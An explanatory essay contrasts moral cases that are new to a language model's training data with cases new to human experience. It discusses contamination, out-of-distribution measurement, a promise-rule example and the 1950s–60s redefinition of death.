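# Moral cases new to an AI model and moral cases new to human experience

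## What "a new moral case" can mean

A moral case is a situation, real or imagined, in which someone has to work out what they ought to do. Some philosophers, going back to Aristotle, have doubted that anyone could write ethics down as a set of rules that apply mechanically to new cases. In artificial intelligence, developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on a vast body of text, and people then bring those models problems that the text may not contain. Both fields discuss "novel" or "unfamiliar" cases, but a case can be new in two different ways. It can be unlike anything in a particular model's training data, or unlike anything that human beings have had to live with and settle among themselves.

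Julian's family is celebrating his grandmother's eightieth birthday at an expensive seafood restaurant. Beaming, she serves him the first portion of her favorite dish, grilled octopus, while everyone else raises a glass and waits for the toast. A week earlier, Julian finished a book on octopus intelligence whose author compared the animals' consciousness to that of sophisticated mammals. What should he do? In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave this story to six language models. They took their stories from an unpublished collection so that none could have appeared in the models' training data. Yet most adults could say something sensible about Julian's situation straight away, because people have always had to eat, or find a way to avoid eating, what a loving host serves them.

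Suppose Shriya, a conscious artificial person, pays for a yearly backup of her memories and character. In July she promises to give some lectures in China. Soon afterwards she dies in a parachuting accident, and her March backup goes into a new body. The restored Shriya has no memory of the promise and dreads the trip. Must she go? The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), suggests that perhaps she should if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it dates from her childhood.

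Nobody has ever been in Shriya's position, but many people have written about similar ones. In an old mailing-list post, Fabulich argued that whatever ties people to the promises of their past selves ties them equally to their living duplicates. Carboncopies, an organization concerned with copying minds, has asked which copy of a spouse stays married and how copies might divide an inheritance. The training data of a model trained on a broad range of web text very probably includes discussions like these. The backup case is therefore probably familiar to the models even though it is new to people, which is the reverse of the octopus case.

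### New to whom, and under what description

The two kinds of newness make sense if "new" describes how a case relates to a stock of earlier cases, such as the texts in a model's training data or the disputes a community has settled. A case is new when nothing in that stock is similar enough to count as the same sort of thing. The answer may change with the choice of stock, the way the case is described, or the degree of similarity required.

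Whether a case counts as new depends heavily on how it is described, and Kilov and colleagues point out that any real situation has infinitely many descriptions. No one has faced Julian's dinner before if the description includes the lemon and herbs, but people have dealt with guests who have scruples about the food since ancient times. Similarly, if Shriya's case is described as deciding whether to keep a promise she cannot remember making, people with amnesia and people who made promises while drunk have faced it too. If the description specifies that she made the promise after her last backup, nobody has faced it before.

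A case can be made to seem new or familiar by the choice of words, but some descriptions are better than others for judging whether it is new. A useful description keeps the morally relevant features, the facts that bear on what ought to be done, and drops the rest. It keeps the grandmother's pride, for example, and leaves out the herbs. But picking out those features already takes moral judgment. Someone puzzled about Shriya's promise wants to know precisely whether the gap in her memory, the new body or the five months matter. So nobody can establish that a case is morally the same as an earlier one without first doing some of the moral thinking it calls for.

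Whether a case counts as new also depends on the standard of likeness, as Kilov and colleagues' procedure illustrates. They picked thirty stories from a pool of 351, asked the model GPT-4o to rewrite them without the morally loaded language, and had a moral philosopher choose the best twelve. GPT-4o was also one of the six models they tested, so although the plots were new to it, the prose style was partly its own work. A case can also stop being new to models. Kilov and colleagues have since published all twelve stories, so a model trained today may well have them in its training data.

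A case is *new to the model* when it is unlike the model's training data, under a stated description and a stated measure of likeness. Researchers use several such measures, which sometimes give different results. A case is *new to human experience* when no human community has yet had to live with or settle a case of its kind. A third term is useful because the philosophical arguments are about rules. A case is *new to a code* when the people who wrote a given set of rules made no provision for it.

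The second definition includes the words "of a kind" because a case can have unfamiliar details and still raise a familiar moral question. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes a stranger who offers you a million dollars to paint your neighbor's mailbox blue. The paper presents this as a case that people have never been in or heard about, yet many people agree that painting the mailbox would be permissible, especially if the neighbor gets a good share of the money. The case is new to almost everyone who hears it, but it is not new to human experience in the sense used here, because communities have been settling quarrels over damaged property and fair compensation for as long as there has been property. Elsewhere, the paper uses "novel situation" to mean one that an AI system has not been exposed to in its training data. Readers can confuse the two meanings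 without noticing, especially with the mailbox case, which is odd enough that it was unlikely to have appeared in training data or happened to anyone.

The simplest model for this kind of relativity comes from Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and computers. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a raveled sleeve. Shakespeare made this comparison first, but it is new to the girl, and Boden thinks it would be churlish to deny that it is creative.

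The analogy helps up to a point. Boden treats H-creativity as a special case of P-creativity, because a person's earlier thoughts are part of history, so an idea that is new in all history must also be new to that person. But neither a model's training data nor a community's experience contains the other, which is how the backup case can be old in one and new in the other. Counting a case as historically old once anyone has written about it would remove this difference, but then a mailing list would have been enough to make Shriya's predicament old, and it plainly was not. Boden is also describing ideas that people produce, which she requires to be surprising and valuable, whereas moral cases mostly happen to people, and many are dull or unwelcome.

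### How a language model arrives at a moral verdict

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The text includes advice columns, novels, court judgments and arguments between strangers about who was in the wrong. To predict such text well, the model has to learn a lot about how people judge one another. Given a letter to an advice columnist, a model at this stage will continue the text, perhaps with the columnist's reply or with another letter.

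*Post-training* is the further training that turns this into something that behaves like an assistant. Developers use example conversations and rankings that mark some responses as better than others, and some also start from written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values it wants the model to have, and describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes behavior. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the company uses the document to generate example interactions, rankings of responses and guidance for particular scenarios, which then inform updates to the model. The written principles therefore reach the model partly as more cases.

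When a user describes a dilemma, the model generates an answer piece by piece from numbers that pretraining and post-training have both shaped, rather than looking the dilemma up in a table of precedents or going through a list of rules. This is another reason to specify which stage a claim of newness refers to, since a type of case that is rare in the pretraining text may be common in the post-training examples.

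Most researchers have tested whether those answers match people's. *Verdict prediction* means outputting the moral judgment that people would give, or have given, on a described case. In Jin and colleagues' formal version of the task, the model receives a rule *n* ("no cutting in line") and a short description *t* of someone who wants to break it. It must return a value *p*, which is 1 if people tend to think that breaking the rule is permissible in that case and 0 if they tend to think the rule should stand. About 88 percent of 86 respondents said that a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may order ahead of the queue at a deli, so the right output is 1. Under 5 percent said that a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours may skip to the front, so the right output is 0. Verdict prediction is always relative to a particular population. These respondents lived in the United States,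 so a model that scores well has matched the judgments of US residents.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize existing evaluations for mostly testing whether models can match human judgments in this way. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The warning is fair, but it relies on there being a right answer apart from what people say, which is easier to grant for division than for Julian's octopus. It also doesn't show that models can only predict, and the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* puts the best current systems probably above the median human at moral reasoning. The comparison shows only that a correct prediction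 is weak evidence about how the system reached it.

### What people have that the text records

Human beings get their verdicts from a *moral practice*, the shared activity of judging, excusing, blaming, promising and settling disputes through which a community uses its moral concepts. For example, people make promises, rely on them and release each other from them. They forgive a friend who broke a promise because of illness and reproach one who couldn't be bothered to keep it. Children learn which excuses work largely by watching adults accept some and reject others. Rules are also part of moral practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that to many people ordinary moral practice seems full of principles, such as "keep your promises" and "do not steal."

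But knowing how to get from the cases you were taught to the next one may depend on more than principles. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, draws on a passage about words by the philosopher Stanley Cavell. People learn a word in a few contexts and can then use it in others, and nothing guarantees that they will all do so in the same way. Cavell thinks that they mostly do, because they share interests, feelings and a sense of "what is similar to what else, what a rebuke, what forgiveness." If that is right, the standard of similarity that makes a case count as old or new is one people share through living together.

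Text records a good deal of this activity, which is why pretraining can teach a model so much about it. There is text about Shriya's case, but no practice for it to record. No audience has ever waited in a lecture hall for a speaker whose backup predates the invitation, and then had to decide whether to be angry with her. A researcher could poll people about it tomorrow, and a model could learn to predict the results, but they would be first impressions from people who had never had to act on them. Schwitzgebel concludes that if such beings ever exist, people will have to develop new words, concepts and customs, and a survey can't report on customs that don't exist yet.

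### Not yet met by whom?

The *uncodifiability* thesis is the claim that no finite set of rules, applied mechanically, yields the right verdict in every case. In McDowell's version, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which mechanically applying even the most subtle and thoughtful code would strike its author as wrong. The author need not have changed their mind, because their view of the matter never fitted a formula.

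*Virtues and rules* describes the attack on "mechanical" rule-based procedures as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. The criticism has also spread well beyond philosophy. Anthropic says it prefers judgment to strict rules partly because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation," whereas good judgment "can adapt to novel situations." OpenAI revised its guidelines for models in October 2026, partly to help them apply human values in unfamiliar situations, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Philosophers make a similar claim for practical wisdom, the learned ability to see what a situation calls for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the wise person's moral knowledge as extending to a broad range of novel circumstances, but also mentions the view that such wisdom can fail in utterly novel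 ones.

When defenders of uncodifiability say that rules fail on new cases, they might mean new in any of three senses. The cases might be new to the people who wrote the rules, and then a larger committee, or a model trained on millions of other people's disputes, could cover much of what the rules missed. They might be new to the person applying the rules. McDowell writes of pupils who go on "to novel instances" after a little teaching, and those instances may be familiar to the teacher. Or they might be new to everyone, in which case there is no settled human judgment for a pupil or a machine to learn. Rules might also fail on familiar cases, and then novelty doesn't explain the failure.

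## Cases new to the model

Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand letters to an advice columnist about promises, each with the columnist's verdict, and holds back another five hundred to test it. One of these is from a man who skipped his cousin's housewarming after promising to come. Many of the training letters are about people who skipped weddings, birthdays and barbecues, so the man's letter is an *unseen instance of a familiar kind*. Testing on such cases is the usual way to find out whether a model has learned more than the answers to its training examples.

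Another letter comes from a woman who missed a party because she was pulling a neighbor out of a fire. If some training letters include broken promises and others include rescues, but none includes both, hers is an *unseen combination of familiar features*. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new material, uses the term *compositional generalization* for the ability to get such cases right by recombining elements learned earlier. A letter from Shriya, who was restored from a backup made before her promise, has a *feature absent from training* if none of the ten thousand correspondents had ever been restored from a backup.

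A model's success with the housewarming letter is poor evidence that it will succeed with Shriya's, yet researchers use the term "out of distribution" for both. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) train a model to apply a chosen ethical framework to "out-of-distribution" scenarios. Their formal definition requires only that no scenario appear in both the training set and the evaluation set, and they took both sets from one collection of 680 dilemmas. The housewarming letter is also out of distribution by that definition. The usual definition is stricter. The *training distribution* is the pattern of cases and their frequencies from which the training data come, and a case is *out of distribution* when it comes from a different pattern.

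### A change in the cases and a change in the verdicts

Statisticians have an exact way to say how two patterns differ. Let *x* be the description of a case and *y* the verdict on it. The training distribution gives every pair of description and verdict a probability, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each case description turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability of each verdict given the description. The 2022 review sorts shifts by which factor changes between training and testing.

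In a *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. If a hospital adopted the advice-column model, for example, the model would receive questions about withdrawing treatment instead of questions about weddings. Any description that appeared in both settings would still deserve the same verdict.

In a *concept shift*, which the review mostly calls label shift, P(x) stays the same and P(y|x) changes. For example, in 1926 a teacher canes a boy for talking in class, and many of the parents who hear about it think he deserved it. If the same sentence described a teacher today, people in much of the world would think the boy didn't deserve it. When P(x) and P(y|x) both change, the review calls it a *full shift*.

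In the caning example, whether *y* has changed depends on what it stands for. It has changed if *y* is the verdict people give. But if *y* is the right verdict, and caning a child for talking was already wrong in 1926, then *y* has not changed and the older data contain mistakes. Moral datasets nearly always record the verdicts people give, because researchers can collect those. Whether the right verdict has changed is an ethical question that counting people's verdicts cannot answer.

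Rewording a description can turn one kind of shift into the other. The review's example is the phrase "it doesn't run," which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Naming the product gives two different descriptions, so the labels no longer conflict. Similarly, adding the year to the caning story turns a change of verdict into a change in the mix of cases.

These definitions do not fully cover new cases. If a description never occurs in training, verdicts on it have no training frequency, so P(y|x) is undefined for it. A researcher who says that only the mix of cases has changed is therefore assuming that some rule behind the training verdicts extends to the missing cases, but often several rules fit those verdicts equally well.

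### Eight cases, six of them in training

A small example shows this. Someone has made a promise, and each case consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether the promise is broken, whether the act saves a life, and whether the promisee has released the promiser. (Anyone who thinks a promise can't be broken after a release can read "broken" as "the promiser doesn't do what they promised.") The model trains on six of the eight possible combinations and has to work out the other two. The last four columns give the verdicts of four possible rules.

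| In training? | Broken | Life saved | Released | Either excuse will do | Only a life excuses | Only release excuses | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| yes | no | yes | no | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| yes | no | no | yes | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| yes | no | yes | yes | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| yes | yes | no | no | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
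| yes | yes | yes | yes | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| no | yes | yes | no | fine | fine | wrong | wrong |
| no | yes | no | yes | fine | wrong | fine | wrong |

All four rules agree with every training verdict. They would also all get full marks on a held-out test made up of further instances of the same six combinations. They differ only when someone who hasn't been released from a promise breaks it to save a life, and when someone who has been released breaks it with no life at stake. Neither case involves a new feature or a new pair of features, because one of the training cases has all three. Most readers will think it obvious that either excuse is enough, but they didn't learn that from the six training cases.

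Two unseen combinations with two possible verdicts each leave 2 × 2 = 4 rules that fit the training data, and each further unseen combination doubles the number. Suppose a fourth feature, that the promiser cannot remember promising, never occurs in training. Ten of the sixteen combinations are then unseen, and 1,024 rules fit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied artificial problems of the same form with seven yes-or-no inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations, which left 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) rules that fitted the training data perfectly. A learner that chose among those rules at random did no better than chance on the remaining combinations.

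Their networks often did much better than chance, and their explanation is a built-in bias. The probability that a randomly initialized network computes a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, so training tends to produce simple rules. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by changing the spread of the network's starting values. Networks with the weaker bias still fitted the training data perfectly, but they made many more mistakes on the unseen cases when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both sorts of network did badly.

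How much this helps with ethics depends on whether the right rule is simple, and on what counts as simple. "Only a life excuses" uses two of the three features, whereas "either excuse will do" uses all three. But "either excuse will do" is also simple in one sense, because only one case in eight counts as wrong under it, so a preference for simplicity could lead a model to either rule.

In systems that companies build, the choice among such rules can depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. They trained models for tasks in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that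 fixes a model's starting values. The resulting models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests that differed from the training data. So a developer could train two moral advisers in the same way on the same letters and get different answers from them about the woman at the fire.

More varied training data can narrow the choice. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which certain symbols tended to fill certain roles in a rule during training. The test then reversed those roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed the test if each symbol had always filled the same role in training. Models trained with a larger vocabulary passed no matter how closely symbols and roles had been linked. By analogy, a model trained only on stories of nephews breaking promises to aunts might learn something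 about nephews, while a model trained on stories about every sort of promiser is more likely to learn something about promises. This result is encouraging because large language models train on very varied text, though the rules in the experiment were artificial and had definite right answers.

### Finding out what a large model has seen

In the small example anyone can list the missing cases, but outsiders usually can't do that for a commercial model because its developer hasn't published the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if no sample is available. They add that pretraining data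 are often not fully observable. *OODBench* (2026) describes the same problem for models that handle both images and text, most of which are closed or released with their parameters but not their data. Researchers then tend to assume, without checking, that their test differs from the training data. The 2022 review calls this *assumed shift*.

*Contamination*, the presence of test items in the training data, is hard to check for even when the data are public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all of the post-training data and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of one set of logic puzzles, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. More often they found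 *semantic duplicates*, which pose the same task in different words. At least 76 percent of the problems in one programming test and all of those in another had such duplicates. Standard filters match text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much the duplicates matter. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test called MuSR. The model's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. It did not improve on a related test, although it had done little better than guessing on that test before the training. They call improvement on unseen instances of a familiar kind *shallow generalization*, which an observer may mistake for a general gain in reasoning. In a further experiment, they used only four duplicates per puzzle in 10,000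 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, and scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

Moral tests are at least as exposed to semantic duplicates in the training data. A duplicate of Julian's dinner might be a forum post about a vegetarian niece and her uncle's Thanksgiving turkey. No text filter would connect the two, and millions of families must have produced something similar. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A competent judge can usually tell whether two programming problems meet that definition, but whether the niece's case and Julian's meet it is part of the moral question, because the intelligence of octopuses may make his case different from hers.

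Researchers can be surer of what a model hasn't seen if its training data stops at a set date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on English text from before 1931. A divorcing couple's quarrel over frozen embryos should therefore be new to it. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on recent web text, so that researchers can check whether a failure comes from the lack of later text or from the limits of a small model.

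Information from after a model's cutoff can still get into its training data, however. Despite filtering, talkie can give some details about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,344 historical events for *A Language Model from 1913*, partly to check that their model's cutoff holds. Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that using a current Claude model to rate talkie's answers influenced talkie's behavior.

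Telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date, such as 1930, does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instead used talkie for their study, which included having a model evaluate morally contested situations as good, bad or neither.

### Measuring the distance

Judging whether a case is unlike the training data requires a measure of similarity, and the easiest to compute is shared wording. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words or word fragments. On one common definition, a text counts as seen if it shares at least one n-gram of a chosen length with the training data. Researchers can now search a model's entire training data for shared wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares an open model's answer with all 3.2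 billion documents in the model's training data in about four and a half seconds. When the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the system matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

Changing a few names is enough to defeat this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace could no longer find the true source of longer pieces of code once the variables were renamed, because every new name interrupted a run of matching text. The search would miss a story about Priya and a plate of squid for the same reason.

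The absence of shared wording also doesn't show that a text is new in any interesting sense. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them. Some had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed an easily continued pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced this to about 1 percent, but the researchers found no single n-gram length that works as a general definition of "seen."

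Their result also weakens a popular test for closed models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes giving a model the opening of a text, sampling several continuations, and treating a close resemblance to the real continuation as a sign that the text was in the training data. But a model may sometimes guess the continuation well without having been trained on the text.

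A less literal measure compares *internal representations*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts a text as it processes it. Texts on similar subjects tend to get similar lists, even when their wording differs. Spiesberger and colleagues used this method as a first pass to find duplicates, and 60 to 85 percent of the closest matches were real duplicates. But when they trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts nearest to the MuSR puzzles, its accuracy barely changed.

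In ethics, nearness of subject can also miss real likeness. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, give the examples of kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed. The two have little in common as pieces of text, yet the dataset they come from files both under the subversion of authority. The authors argue that current training methods mostly help a model with situations whose representations resemble those of training examples. If so, distance between representations may be a fair guide to where a model will struggle, and still a poor guide to which cases are morally alike. (The example also shows how debatable moral labels can be. Many people would say that what is wrong with expelling the birthday boy is cruelty.)

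The third measure is likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and a researcher can convert it into a score for surprise:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Levine and colleagues computed this score for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after their model's 1930 cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The measure therefore detects novelty when averaged over thousands of descriptions, but it is much less dependable for a single case, because unusual wording also raises the score. A familiar quarrel in dialect might score higher than Shriya's predicament in plain English. In a long letter, the one clause that makes the case new may hardly affect the average.

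All three measures can also miss the effect of a small word like "not". "She had released him from the promise" and "she had not released him from the promise" share most of their words, are about the same subject, and are both ordinary English. But in the table above, when no life is at stake, that difference decides whether breaking the promise is fine or wrong. A training set could contain many sentences that are close to a test case by all three measures and still lack the combination of facts that matters.

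### Is anything out of distribution for a model that has read nearly everything?

Some researchers doubt that any case is still new to the largest models. Their training data include court reports, novels, philosophers' thought experiments and many online arguments, so it is hard to think of a moral case that resembles nothing in them. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical study of how models learn representations, holds that pretraining sets are so large that they very probably contain any given test item. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in and out of distribution "blurry" for models trained on text from across the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that huge, mixed datasets make it hard to see the limits of what a model can generalize to.

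The objection is strongest when cases are described loosely, such as "someone has a reason to break a promise." Once the descriptions include the morally relevant features, the number of combinations grows far faster than any library. Forty yes-or-no features make about 1.1 trillion combinations. The 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would cover less than a third of one percent of them, even if each document described a different combination. A model could manage with far fewer examples if each feature always counted the same way regardless of the other features present, but some philosophers deny that moral features work this way.

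A distribution includes how often things occur as well as which things occur, and *Contextures* allows for shifts in the proportions of different groups of data. A single mailing-list post about duplicates and their promises does not make such cases common in training.

Wang and colleagues also tie the notion to a stage of training. They call a case *x* out of distribution for stage *k* if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. A case is out of distribution for the model as a whole if it is out of distribution for at least one stage that matters to the task. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be ordinary in the pretraining data but unlike the later examples used to train the model to follow instructions. A failure on such a request would come from not following the instructions rather than from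 missing knowledge, so more facts wouldn't help.

A moral case can also be familiar from pretraining but new to post-training. A model that has read about backups and duplicates in pretraining may be able to lay out the arguments about Shriya's promise, but its advice to her is harder to predict if nothing like her case came up in post-training. In the Cosmos Institute essay, Seth Lazar reports a similar pattern, in which models' preferences were more coherent for statements close to their alignment training than for statements further away. Lazar suspects that in unfamiliar cases, the character formed in post-training gives way to the jumble of characters in the pretrained model. Lazar's group plans to test this hypothesis.

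Defining "out of distribution" relative to a stage of training keeps the term meaningful, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and post-training data are often as secret as pretraining data. Being out of distribution is also not a single property. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested models on several out-of-distribution datasets over the course of training. After controlling for performance on in-distribution data, they found that doing better on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, depending on the model. Knowing only that a model "generalizes out of distribution" therefore gives little idea of how it will do on the next unfamiliar case.

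A familiar dilemma can be new to a model in its form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a test resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the goals, the form of interaction or the hidden assumptions change. Any large body of text contains many written dilemmas that end with a question like "What should she do?" A model that is sorting its user's email and finds a promise the user is about to break faces this kind of problem in a much less familiar form.

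Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more practical version of the objection, that developers may no longer need models that generalize far because they can include every common task in the training data. They accept that this may work for many purposes, but reply that filling in between known examples may not be the same in practice as handling new ones. The strategy has a further limit for moral cases. If a developer wrote several hundred examples about restored backups, attached verdicts and added them to post-training, Shriya's case would be in distribution for that model. But the verdicts would be the developer's own, because no community has settled such a case.

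## Cases new to human moral experience

The developer who makes up moral verdicts about beings restored from backups knows no less about them than anyone else. People have imagined such beings, and some have written well about them, but nobody has had to live with one. Whether the case is new to human experience depends on whether experience means imagining a case, ruling on it or living with it.

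A ruling settles a case, in the sense used here, only if real people have had the dispute. In the 1690s John Locke asked readers to suppose that a prince's soul, with all its memories, had entered a cobbler's body. Philosophers still argue about which man the result would be, but no one has ever had to decide whether to treat such a man as the cobbler. A parliament could pass a law giving every human duplicate half a vote, but it would learn nothing from the law, because there are no duplicates to vote under it, complain about it or find a loophole in it.

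A case can be part of human moral experience even if people have never settled it. People have lived with abortion for thousands of years and still disagree bitterly about it, but they know who has abortions, what those people say afterwards, and how strict and lax rules have worked out.

A case can also be familiar in one community and new in another. If two widows of the same man both claim his farm, their dispute is routine where the law lets a man have two wives, but it puzzles a judge where the law allows only one. By the definition used here, a case is no longer new to human experience once any community has dealt with it. It may still be new to the judge, who can find out how other courts handled it but may have good reasons not to follow them.

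### Three grades of novelty

Unfamiliar cases differ in how much of existing moral practice still applies to them. The mildest sort is a *new instance* of an old kind of case. Electric scooters are recent, but someone who leaves one across a narrow pavement, blocking a neighbor in a wheelchair, has done what inconsiderate people used to do with handcarts. Such a case is not new to human experience.

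A *new mixture* combines considerations that people already know separately. Suppose a couple divorces and only one of them wants to use their frozen embryos. That person has relied on an agreement and may have no other chance of having a child, while the other doesn't want to become a parent. Both claims are familiar, but no court had to weigh them against each other in this form until it became possible to freeze and store embryos.

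The most radical sort of case has a *missing presupposition*. Moral concepts rely on facts so constant that nobody states them: one person has one body, nobody can duplicate a person, death is final, and minds can be counted. "The promiser must keep the promise" works because exactly one person is "the promiser." If two people fit that description equally well, nobody can apply the rule without first deciding whom it is about. Unlike the divorcing couple, who know whose claims are in conflict and disagree about how much each claim weighs, people faced with a duplicate might agree about all the weights and still not know whose claims they were weighing.

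These grades do not measure difficulty. Choosing which of two dying patients gets the last hospital bed is an old problem, but a terrible one. A case involving duplicates may be new, yet nobody needs a theory of duplicates to know that torturing both would be wrong. A case's grade also depends on how the case is described, as newness does in general. For example, someone who regards an embryo as a child might say that freezing embryos removed a presupposition about how children come into the world, rather than just combining old claims.

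### The redefinition of death

People have already had to deal on a large scale with an assumption that stopped holding. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody needed to decide which loss counted as death. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) describes how machines made it possible for some of these functions to continue after others had stopped. Claude Beck restarted a human heart with an electric shock in 1947, and the first mass-produced ventilator appeared in 1955. Hospitals then had patients whose brains had stopped working but whose hearts kept beating, sometimes for days, because a ventilator was pushing air into their lungs.

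Doctors had to decide what to do with these patients before anyone had a rule. In 1954 the Boston neurologist Robert Schwab examined a patient with a massive brain hemorrhage who had no reflexes, no breathing and no detectable electrical activity in the brain. Schwab's team considered the patient dead despite the beating heart and turned off the respirator. The French neurologists Mollaret and Goulon, who described the same condition in 1959, were more hesitant. They called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, and asked whether doctors had the right to stop treatment on criteria that "pretend to know the boundary between life and death."

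Outside hospitals, the idea that a breathing person could be dead was still strange. In April 1957 Hugh Smith and his wife, Lucy Coleman Smith, were in a car crash in Arkansas. He died at the scene, and she died in hospital 17 days later without waking up. A petitioner asked the courts to find that they had died at the same moment, and offered evidence from "modern medical science." The state's Supreme Court called the claim "quite unusual and unique," consulted a law dictionary, and refused to hear the evidence. "One breathing, though unconscious, is not dead," it ruled in 1958. Four years earlier, a Boston hospital had already acted on the idea that such a patient could be dead.

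Organ transplants made it urgent to decide when a person is dead. *The first organ transplant from a brain-dead donor* (2005) reports that the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre performed that transplant in 1963 and that many of his colleagues thought it unethical. In December 1967 Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2018), the ethicist Robert Truog recalled the resulting worry about whether donors were already dead when surgeons took their hearts, or whether removing the hearts killed them.

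Early in 1968 the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up an ad hoc committee. Most of its members were doctors and scientists, but it also included a lawyer, a historian and an ethicist. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), gave two reasons for wanting a new criterion of death. Patients without working brains were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and "obsolete criteria" caused controversy over obtaining organs.

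The committee then set out tests. The patient must not respond even to intense pain, must not move or breathe unaided, and must have no reflexes. Doctors should check for breathing by switching off the respirator for three minutes. A flat reading of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors should repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

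The report also said that doctors should declare the patient dead and only then turn off the respirator. Otherwise, the committee explained, they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive. The committee thought no new statute was necessary, because American law already left it to physicians to determine when someone had died. It proposed changing only one criterion to deal with the new case, and the existing rules about wills, burials and homicide could then apply to the patient as they did to any other dead person.

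The committee's members were less sure whether they had redefined death or only described a hopeless condition. De Georgia reports that even Schwab urged Beecher not to attempt a redefinition, whereas the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in a draft and wrote "death." The published text calls an organ that has permanently stopped working dead "for all practical purposes." Historians also disagree about motives. De Georgia argues that transplantation was not a main driving force, since Schwab and others had been developing the idea from the early 1950s. *A change of heart and a change of mind?* finds that transplant interests were particularly influential in shaping the final criteria. Both may be right, because the idea could predate transplantation and people who needed organs could still have shaped its official wording.

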